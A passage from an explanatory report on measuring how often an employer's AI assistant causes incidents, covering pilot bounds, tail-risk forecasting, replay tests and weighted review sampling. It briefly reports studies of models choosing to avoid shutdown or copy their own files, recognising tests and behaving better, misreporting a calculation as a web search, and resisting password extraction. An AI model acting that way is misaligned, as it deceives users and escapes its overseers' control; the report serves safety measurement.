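The rule also assumes independent queries, so if failures cluster, the pilot is worth fewer than 30,000 separate trials.

### Bounds when the pilot has incidents

If the pilot has k serious incidents instead of none, the same reasoning gives an exact binomial bound. The firm looks for the rate p at which k or fewer incidents would have a probability of 5 per cent:

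Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. When k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation behind the rule of three. For other values of k, statistical software finds p by trial and error.

| Serious incidents in the pilot | Chance of this result at the invented firm | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound a day at full volume |
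|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 1 | 22% | 1 in 6,300 | 63 |
| 2 | 3% | 1 in 4,800 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1 in 3,900 | 103 |

One serious incident during the pilot raises the bound by more than half, but it also gives the firm an example to investigate, which may matter more than the change in the estimate.

Ordinary incidents are frequent enough for a two-sided interval. If a pilot has 30 incidents in 30,000 queries, the interval runs from about 270 to 570 incidents a day at full volume. At the lower rate, a pilot of that size would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 30 or more incidents, and at the upper rate it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 30 or fewer. If each repair takes half an hour, the firm should plan for 135 to 285 hours of repairs a day. A pilot ten times as long, with 300 incidents, would narrow the range to about 356 to 448 incidents a day.

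### Forecasting from queries that almost fail

A pilot normally runs each query once and records whether it went well. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that succeeds once may fail on the fiftieth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

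Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to forecast failures that a small test does not contain. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method measures how close each query comes to failing and then estimates how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. It has five steps:

1. Take a set of queries, say 1,000, and run each one many times. The share of runs that fail is the estimate of that query's failure probability, p.
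2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Rank the queries by score. The highest of 1,000 represents roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of these shares and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the rarer query of interest, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert its score back into a probability.

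The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, because training results for language models show a similar pattern. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

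If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. At that score the share is 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

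Suppose, for example, that the top 1 in 100 queries fail in 0.1 per cent of runs and the top 1 in 1,000 fail in 1 per cent. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| Query | −log p | Score ψ | Failure probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
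| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

Each time the queries become ten times rarer, −log p shrinks by a third. The probability therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and never exceeds 100 per cent. Multiplying the probability by ten at every step would give 100 per cent for the top 1 in 100,000. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 99 per cent instead of 13 per cent.

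At full volume, the invented firm would receive about four queries a day at or above the 1-in-100,000 level. If each has a 13 per cent chance of causing a failure, these queries alone would cause one about every two days. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none at that level.

The method needs many runs of each query. If the firm runs each query 100 times, the smallest failure rate it can observe above zero is 1 per cent, so a query that fails in 0.1 per cent of runs will usually show no failures. Its score is then minus infinity, which can't be used to fit a line. Measuring such a query takes several thousand runs, so 1,000 queries could require several million. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among the top ten.

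### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, then divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and their base models.

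In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence instead of running queries repeatedly, which would have taken much more compute. For comparison, they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Error of the line method | Error of the log-normal method |
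|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is too large for setting staffing levels. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The line method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. How often a method underestimates risk may matter more to an employer than its average error, because an underestimate makes an unsafe assistant look ready.

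The researchers did use repeated runs in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 queries. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The test that came closest to measuring unintended actions used multiple-choice questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them unwanted, such as gaining more power, avoiding a shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for example for a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose the unwanted action under the set that made it most likely. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no instructions in the evaluation set had made the unwanted action the more likely choice,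 the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

Those last cases resemble a clean pilot, and the advantage was small in them. Choosing an answer on a test also differs from operating a calendar or a personnel system, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. But an employer whose staff build their own agents has a similar problem, because every agent has its own instructions and nobody can test them all.

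Later tests on real prompts were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to messages labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

They also worked out why such forecasts fail. Random variation in the top ten scores usually pushes the forecast up. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. It is too low when the larger set contains a rare and risky kind of query that the smaller one lacks. A kind of query that occurs once in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the invented firm's pilot, yet it arrives four times a day at full volume. A line through the other queries' scores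 can't predict it if those queries contain no information about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They tested this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and an employer that rents a model from a supplier usually can't retrain it in this way. Angell and colleagues instead reduce the number of runs needed for step 1. They deliberately make a copy of the model less safe, collect failures from it, and correct for how much more likely the copy was to produce them. This gives similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs, and the estimates also helped to predict the worst case on unseen queries, but the method requires access to the model's internal calculations. They also found that harmless rewording can change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so the failure rate measured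 for one employee's wording is weak evidence about a colleague's.

Other researchers estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating from a line. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calculates the probability of one specified event and proposes combining such estimates with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten of the prompts at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. This method can estimate that probability without tens of thousands of trials.

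Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's answers, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But they used it to look for excessively long answers to artificially generated prompts. They warn that the results do not show how often a behaviour occurs in real use, so an employer could use them to compare two models but not to predict daily incidents.

### How pilot queries differ from later ones

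Both the rule of three and the forecasting method assume that later queries come from the same mix as the tested ones. Pilots rarely meet this condition, because their users are often volunteers who like new software, write careful requests and forgive mistakes. After general release, the assistant also serves people who are in a hurry, write in other languages or have never used such a tool.

In the earlier case, 5 per cent of the invented firm's queries change, send or delete something, and one in 50 of these goes wrong. If sales and personnel staff join after the pilot and raise the share of such queries to 10 per cent, incidents double to 800 a day. The upper end of the pilot's 95 per cent interval was 570, because the interval allows only for chance, not for a change in the mix of queries.

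New permissions are even harder to assess. If the firm connects the payroll system after the pilot, then n, the number of payroll changes in the pilot, is zero, and 3/n gives no bound. The same applies to any task that nobody attempted during those 20 days, such as preparing annual pay reviews.

A small change in the mix of queries can greatly affect rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of queries that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases. In one experiment, they instructed a model never to reveal a password and made forecasts using only the mildest attempts to extract it. The squared forecast error was more than four times as high as when the test included all kinds of attempts.

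The model can change too. Bajaj recounts how developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. They learned of it from one another on forums about a week after it began. At full volume, the invented firm's assistant would handle 2.8 million queries in a week's delay. An employer can ask its supplier for a fixed version, but once that version is retired, the pilot's results no longer describe the model in use.

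It is uncertain how much the mix matters in practice. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's behaviour on conversations from before and after its release. They estimate that the change in conversations alone would have made their forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. But both sets of conversations came from members of the public using ChatGPT. They also caution that the result may not hold when a model gains substantially new abilities, and giving an assistant access to payroll is that kind of change.

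### Pilot designs that narrow the gap

**Stratified recruitment** replaces volunteers with a planned mix of staff. The employer divides staff into groups by department, role or language, invites people at random within each group, and weights each group's results by its expected share of queries at full volume. The employer can also recruit more heavily from the groups where the risk is greatest, as long as the weights correct for this.

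Suppose the invented firm's personnel department will make 2 per cent of all queries but cause 90 per cent of serious incidents, because it can change other people's records. About one in 2,200 of the department's queries would then cause a serious incident. A 30,000-query pilot without personnel staff would have a 97 per cent chance of producing no serious incidents. If personnel staff made 10,000 of those queries, the chance of at least one serious incident would be 99 per cent.

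If the pilot found four serious incidents, all in that department, the weighted estimate would be 0.02 × 4/10,000, or 3.2 a day at full volume, which is close to the true number. Without the weights, the firm would predict 53. The pilot would not prove that the other departments are safe, because their 20,000 clean queries are still consistent with up to 59 serious incidents a day. Dividing the pilot equally among 20 departments would leave each with 1,500 queries, so even a department with no incidents would have an upper bound of 1 in 500 on its incident rate.

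**Replay** tests a new model on real queries without involving real users by having it rewrite the last reply in logged conversations, as in OpenAI's check of GPT-5.5. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For the invented firm, an error of that size would mean forecasting about 267 or 600 incidents when the true number is 400.

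Some errors were much larger. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. Overall, the replay was no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. But for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had moved by at least half, it gave a better forecast than that assumption.

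Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Models often recognise invented test questions. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test material as a test, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and about 5 per cent of replayed ones.

An employer has no logs from departments that have never used the assistant, but it may have their old requests to the personnel and IT help desks. These requests come from ordinary staff and cover a full year's seasonal tasks. Older material of a different kind can still help. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Both sets contained only chat, so the result may not extend to queries that change records.

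**Simulated tools** make it possible to replay those queries without sending emails or changing records. A second language model receives each tool call and writes the response the real system would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model each task's original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to other services.

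Another model then tried to tell the real records from the simulated ones. Without the additional material, it mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. With all of it, the model did so in 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing. For an office assistant, the equivalent material would be a copy of the calendars, staff directory and permissions from the day of the query. The copy has to include faults, such as a directory that fails to respond, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The simulation becomes less reliable when the new model takes very different steps from the old one, because the original record then offers little guidance.

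With simulated tools, the hypothetical firm could run its 1.2 million queries without putting any employees at risk. Reading the results would take people 60,000 hours, so software would have to grade most of them, as it did at OpenAI. The resulting upper bound on serious incidents would apply only to the simulated assistant. If the simulation understated these incidents as badly as OpenAI's replay understated the false web searches, a bound of one a day could correspond to about 20 a day in real use.

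## Choosing which queries people review

Even a good pilot or simulation leaves the real number of incidents uncertain, so the employer has to keep measuring after general release. To estimate that number from a sample, it has to record every query and know how likely each one was to be selected.

### What the log has to contain

The log has to include every query, even those that ended in an error message, because reviewers can only sample queries that were logged. For each query in the sample, a reviewer has to establish what the employee asked for, what the assistant did and what the organisation permitted at the time.

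| Entry in the log | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The request and the earlier conversation | whether the employee asked for the action |
| The retrieved passages, with the version of each document | whether the assistant used an old draft or a confidential file |
| Every tool call with its full details | who received the email, or which record changed |
| The result of each call | whether the operation failed or ran twice |
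| Versions of the model, standing instructions and tools | whether errors began with an update |
| The employee's permissions at that moment | whether the organisation allowed the action |

Commercial products record much of this automatically. Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistants records who made a request and when, which files and emails the assistant used, whether it read, created or modified each one, and whether it succeeded. The log also identifies the versions of the agent and the model, and any policy that blocked access. However, it contains references to files, not copies, so a reviewer who opens a file a month later may see a different draft from the one the assistant used.

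The audit log identifies messages only by number. According to Microsoft, compliance managers using Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, read the text through a separate program, and an organisation can choose not to keep the text. Without the text, a reviewer can see that the assistant moved a whole series of meetings but not whether the employee wanted that. Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so if an employee notices after seven months that a personnel record is wrong, nobody can use the audit records to reconstruct the query that changed it.

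### Who may read employees' conversations

An employee may ask the assistant about sick leave or for help with a complaint about a manager, so a complete log contains sensitive personal information. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), requires employers to tell workers the nature, extent and purpose of any monitoring, have a lawful basis for it and use the least intrusive means. Workers can also ask to see the information their employer has gathered about them.

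The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* sets stricter conditions for reading emails and messages. The employer must first complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to workers, and have a clear policy on when it will look at content. The employer would struggle to justify reading content if traffic records served the purpose equally well. The ICO also asks employers to consider leaving some messages unmonitored, such as those to trade union representatives. The guidance is under review because the law has changed. It defines messages as instant messages and workplace chat, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI assistant. Employers in other countries must follow their local privacy and employment laws.

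Reviewers can rarely identify an unintended action from traffic records alone, because they have to compare the action with the request. The employer therefore has reason to read some conversations, but not all of them. If the employer reviews a random 1 per cent of queries, an employee who makes 200 a month can expect a reviewer to read about two of them.

Masking names reduces the intrusion further. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice at Adobe, which sells an assistant to business customers. Non-experts label masked production data, and specialists analyse a sample in detail. But a reviewer who can't see an email's recipients can't tell whether it went to the right people. An employer could instead replace each name with a role, such as "member of the Lyon team".

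The employer can also restrict how it uses the results. The ICO gives the example of a firm that uses door-access records for security but not to evaluate performance. The employer could restrict reviews of the assistant in the same way, so that they aren't used to check on employees. If it exempts some queries from review, such as messages to union representatives, its estimate covers only the remaining queries.

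### Why the number of reviews matters more than the percentage

The simplest sample gives every query the same chance of selection. It has to cover the whole day, because the first 4,000 queries might all come from one time zone.

Suppose that N employees' queries arrive in a day, reviewers read n of them, and a share p of all queries leads to an incident. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, is

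√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Total traffic affects only the second factor, which stays close to 1 unless the sample covers a large part of the traffic. The following figures assume the invented firm's rate of one incident in 1,000 queries.

| Queries a day | Reviews a day | Share reviewed | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 0.047 percentage points |
| 400,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 0.050 percentage points |
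| 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% | 0.050 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 400 | 1% | 0.157 percentage points |

Four thousand reviews give almost the same precision for the incident rate whether they cover 10 per cent of the traffic or 0.1 per cent. A small firm that reviews 1 per cent of 40,000 queries has only 400 reviews, so its margin of error is about three times as large. If a firm converts the rate into incidents a day, the same uncertainty in the rate amounts to ten times as many incidents at ten times the volume.

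For rare events, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many incidents the reviewers find. To estimate the number of incidents to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, they need to find about (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the invented firm, this takes 96,000 reviews. For serious incidents, which are 100 times rarer, it takes 9.6 million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs (2026)* gives the general rule that, for the same relative precision, the number of cases to label grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

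### A 1 per cent random sample

If the invented firm reviews a random 1 per cent of its queries, reviewers read 4,000 a day. That takes 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time reviewers. They find an average of four incidents a day, but only about one of the roughly 100 serious incidents that occur every 25 days.

When reviewers find four incidents, the best estimate for the day is 400, but the 95 per cent range, calculated as for the pilot, runs from roughly 110 to 1,020. The range is wide because small counts vary a lot by chance. Even if there were exactly 400 incidents every day, reviewers would find eight or more on about one day in 20 and none on about one day in 55.

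Adding up several days narrows the range. In the table, the reviewers find the expected number of incidents each time.

| Period | Reviews | Reviewers' hours | Incidents found | 95% range for incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,000 | 200 | 4 | 110 to 1,020 |
| 7 days | 28,000 | 1,400 | 28 | 270 to 580 |
| 30 days | 120,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 330 to 480 |

A monthly average is less useful if the rate changes during the month, but the daily sample can still reveal a large cluster. If a faulty template causes 4,000 incidents in one day, as in the earlier example, each has a 1 per cent chance of selection, so reviewers find about 40 instead of the usual four.

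Serious incidents are too rare for this kind of sample to give a precise estimate of how often they happen. Finding one in 25 days suggests an average of four a day, but the 95 per cent range is from 0.1 to 22. The sample also leaves 99 per cent of serious incidents unread, so the firm needs other ways to find them.

Reading a few cases closely helps reviewers learn what types of failure occur. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* describes an initial review of about 100 traces, records of an agent's steps, for this purpose, but warns that so few can't give a stable estimate of a rare failure rate. At the invented firm, 100 randomly selected queries would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one incident. Reviewers should therefore start with known or suspected incidents to study how the assistant fails, and use a random sample to estimate how often incidents occur.

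### Reviewing some groups more heavily

The employer can stratify its reviews, much as it would a pilot, by drawing a separate random sample from each group of queries. Suppose 380 of the invented firm's 400 daily incidents occur in the 20,000 queries that change, send or delete something. The other 20 occur in the 380,000 queries that only produce an answer, for example because an answer reveals a confidential file. The firm can divide its 4,000 reviews between the two groups in several ways.

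| Reviews of queries with actions | Reviews of answers only | Incidents found a day | Standard error, in incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,800 | 4 | 197 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 38 | 84 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 57 | 98 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 76 | 39, and always misses 20 |

Dividing the reviews in proportion to traffic barely reduces the standard error from the 199 of a simple random sample. Dividing them equally between queries with actions and answers more than halves it. Reviewers then read one in ten queries with actions and one in 190 answers, so each incident they find represents ten in the first group and 190 in the second.

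Moving another 1,000 reviews from answers to queries with actions would find more incidents but make the estimate less precise. Each incident found among the answers would then represent 380, so finding just one by chance would nearly double the day's estimate. The estimate is most precise when reviews are divided in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of queries in a group and p is its incident rate. This is about 2,730 for the queries with actions and 2,760 for the answers, so an equal division is close to ideal. The firm doesn't know these rates in advance, but it can start with estimates from the pilot and adjust them.

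Reviewing only queries with actions gives the estimate that varies least, and it is usually closer to the true number even though it misses 20 incidents. But the estimate would stay at about 380 even if incidents among queries that only received answers increased tenfold. Reviewing a small sample of these apparently safe queries as well protects against missing such an increase.

Stratification can also help reviewers find serious incidents more often. In the earlier example, the personnel department made 2 per cent of queries and caused 90 per cent of serious incidents. If reviewers read 2,000 of that department's 8,000 daily queries, they would find a serious incident on most days instead of one every 25 days.

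### Weighting by risk and correcting for it

An employer can also give each query a risk score, instead of sorting queries into a few groups, and make high-scoring queries more likely to enter the sample. The score might depend on how many people an email would reach, whether the assistant used the personnel system and how many steps the task took. To correct for the uneven selection, the employer counts each incident found as 1/π incidents, where π is the probability of selecting that query, and adds these values to estimate the total.

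For example, 100 of 1,000 queries might have a high risk score and the other 900 a low one. If each group contains 20 incidents, the true rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent.

| Group | Queries | Chance of selection | Reviewed | Incidents found | Each counts as | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 | 1/2 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Low score | 900 | 1/10 | 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
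| Total | 1,000 | | 140 | 12 | | 40 |

Without the correction, the employer would divide 12 incidents by 140 reviews and report a rate of 8.6 per cent, more than twice the true rate. If it then reviewed every high-scoring query, it would find 22 incidents in 190 reviews, and the uncorrected rate would rise to 11.6 per cent although the assistant had not changed. The corrected estimate would still be 4 per cent. Because the employer may later change the scoring rules, it has to store each query's selection probability with the review.

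No correction can account for queries that had no chance of being selected. If the firm reviewed only the high-scoring queries, it would never learn about the 20 incidents in the other group. Reviewing only flagged cases creates the same problem. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies (2026)*, automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Those reviews can reveal a lot about the flagged cases, but they can't measure how many problems the monitors miss.

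### A tested system at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system measures published content rather than an assistant's actions, but like assistant monitoring, it has to find rare cases in more traffic than people can read.

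Each item of content receives a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's weight above zero. If an item has no score yet, Pinterest can assign it the day's median. An item's chance of being selected in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. For an assistant, each query counts once, so C would be 1 and the weight would depend only on the risk score.

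The software can select the sample as traffic arrives, without storing the whole day's content in memory. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with higher weights are therefore more likely to be selected. A language model then labels the selected items, and experts check some of its labels. To estimate the share of harmful views, Pinterest divides the views of each item by its selection probability, adds up the results for the items that break the rule, and divides that total by the same sum for the whole sample.

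In three areas of Pinterest's rules, the weighted samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted only by views. An equally good score would let the invented firm's reviewers find 24 to 46 incidents a day instead of four. The estimate would improve less than these counts suggest, because the incidents would no longer count equally toward it.

Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 300,000 items, about 0.5 per cent of them violations. They drew 10,000 items, 500 times over. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 per cent and narrowed the 95 per cent range by about 46 per cent. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the range by roughly another 15 per cent. At γ = 4, violations made up 20 per cent of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

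This happened because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate. If one of the invented firm's incidents had a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection, finding it would add 20,000 incidents to that day's estimate. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the corrected weight of each sampled item. It is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. At γ = 4, it was about 1 per cent of the actual sample, so 10,000 labels gave about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

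The risk score may become less accurate over time, for example when employees start using a new tool. In simulations, the 95 per cent range widened by 27 per cent when the score deteriorated moderately and by 63 per cent when it deteriorated severely, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the truth. A poor score wastes reviews but does not bias the result, provided the selection probabilities are correct. The effective sample size hardly changed in these simulations, even though the share of violations fell from 1.9 to 0.8 per cent, so an employer should also monitor the number of incidents found.

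Pinterest also calculates the smallest week-to-week change it can detect with 80 per cent probability, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. As a fraction of the usual rate θ, this change is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is half the width of the daily 95 per cent range. In Pinterest's three areas, it was between 5.0 and 6.5 per cent of the usual rate, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. People working at the invented firm's pace would need 500 to 5,000 hours a day to produce that many labels.

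With 4,000 random reviews a day, the smallest change the invented firm could reliably detect is about 75 per cent. Dividing the reviews equally between actions and answers would lower that to about 32 per cent. Both figures are best cases, because the formula treats daily errors as independent. Real rates also drift as the mix of traffic changes, which affects any alarm based on a sample.

### Correcting for mistaken labels

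The calculations so far assume that every label is right. Suppose a reviewer or model recognises a share r of real incidents, its sensitivity, and wrongly labels a share f of harmless queries as incidents, its false-positive rate. If the true incident rate is θ, the measured rate is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (m − f)/(r − f)

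When incidents are rare, even a small false-positive rate has a large effect on the measured rate. If the invented firm's labels have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the measured rate is 0.19 per cent, which implies about 760 incidents a day instead of 400. The estimate misses 40 real incidents but includes about 400 false ones. The correction, (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), recovers the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

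However, a small error in the estimate of f can greatly change the corrected figure. If the firm checked 10,000 queries known to be harmless and found ten false labels, the 95 per cent range for f would be about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The corrected number of incidents could be from about 30 to 630 a day, even before allowing for sampling error. For this reason, Pinterest devotes most of its validation effort to harmless items. It takes them from the same weighted sample, because errors may be more common in risky content than in a convenient test set.

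As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the model's labels and people's labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. For the invented firm, f is more than half the measured rate. False labels usually raise the measured rate of something rare, so Pinterest is also suspicious of sudden rises. When it sees one, it labels the same items again and sends those that most influence the estimate to experts.

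Human reviewers need checking too. On two sets of content labelled by experts, the majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer. At the invented firm, with the error rates above, 4,000 random reviews would produce about eight suspected incidents, which a second person could reread in less than half an hour. This would remove many false alarms, but finding missed incidents would require rereading queries that the first reviewer considered harmless.

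### Getting more information from each review

An employer can also combine stratification with weighting. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into strata, give each stratum a number of reviews in proportion to its size, and select cases within it by risk score. The estimated rate is

Σ (over strata j) W_j × (1/n_j) × Σ (over reviewed cases) z × p/q

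W_j is the stratum's share of all cases, n_j is its number of reviews, and z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Dividing p by q corrects for the weighting, where p is a case's chance of being picked under equal selection and q is its actual chance. Strata prevent an unlucky draw from neglecting a whole group, while the scores direct reviews towards likely errors.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested the method on six datasets. The most relevant contained 342,035 cases, of which a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) had got 0.44 per cent wrong. They compared each method's average squared error with that of a simple random sample.

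| Method, with 500 labels | Efficiency compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Stratified | 2.57 |
| Weighted | 4.18 |
| Stratified and weighted | 6.32 |

An efficiency of 6.32 means that a random sample would need about 3,160 labels to be equally accurate. The combination isn't always more efficient than weighting alone. With 2,500 labels from the same dataset, weighting alone had an efficiency of 4.86 and the combination 4.53, a difference within the margin of error. In a test on handwritten digits with 80 labels, the efficiencies were 3.44 for weighting alone and 2.20 for the combination. But on a small breast cancer dataset, a poor score made weighting alone slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was still better than random sampling.

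These experiments used classifiers, which usually provide a measure of their own uncertainty, whereas an employer would have to construct a risk score for an assistant's actions. The errors in the tests were also at least four times as common as the invented firm's incidents. The combined method is still a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how good the score is.

Language models can reduce the number of human reviews if people still rate a random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a language model rate all N cases and people rate n of them. The estimate is the average of the model's ratings plus the average difference between human and model ratings on those n cases. If the model is consistently too lenient, adding this difference corrects the estimate.

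The number of human reviews depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If people alone would need n* reviews, then the combined method reaches the same precision when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − R²)]

where π is n/N. In Kim's example, people alone would need 200 reviews and R² is 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings bring smaller and smaller savings, and the number of human reviews can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this case.

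Using a model saves fewer human reviews when incidents are rare. If one query in 1,000 is an incident, a model with 90 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent has an R² of 0.43. To match the precision of 96,000 human reviews, the invented firm would still need about 61,000, even if the model rated all 400,000 of the day's queries. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, R² would be 0.81 and the firm would need about 23,000.

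Kim also considers reviewing more of the cases where the model is less reliable. In her examples, which divide cases by type, this reduces the human reviews needed by up to 12.9 per cent. For rare incidents, dividing queries by the model's verdict can help more. The model in the example would mark 760 queries a day as incidents, of which 360 would be real. If people read all 760 and a random 3,240 of the others, the standard error would be about 70 incidents, compared with 199 for 4,000 random reviews. Most of the remaining error comes from the 40 incidents that the model missed.

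Kim's formula assumes that human ratings are correct, and it needs an estimate of R² from a pilot. If that estimate is too high, the employer will schedule too few human reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a cautious value.

### Adobe's representative subset

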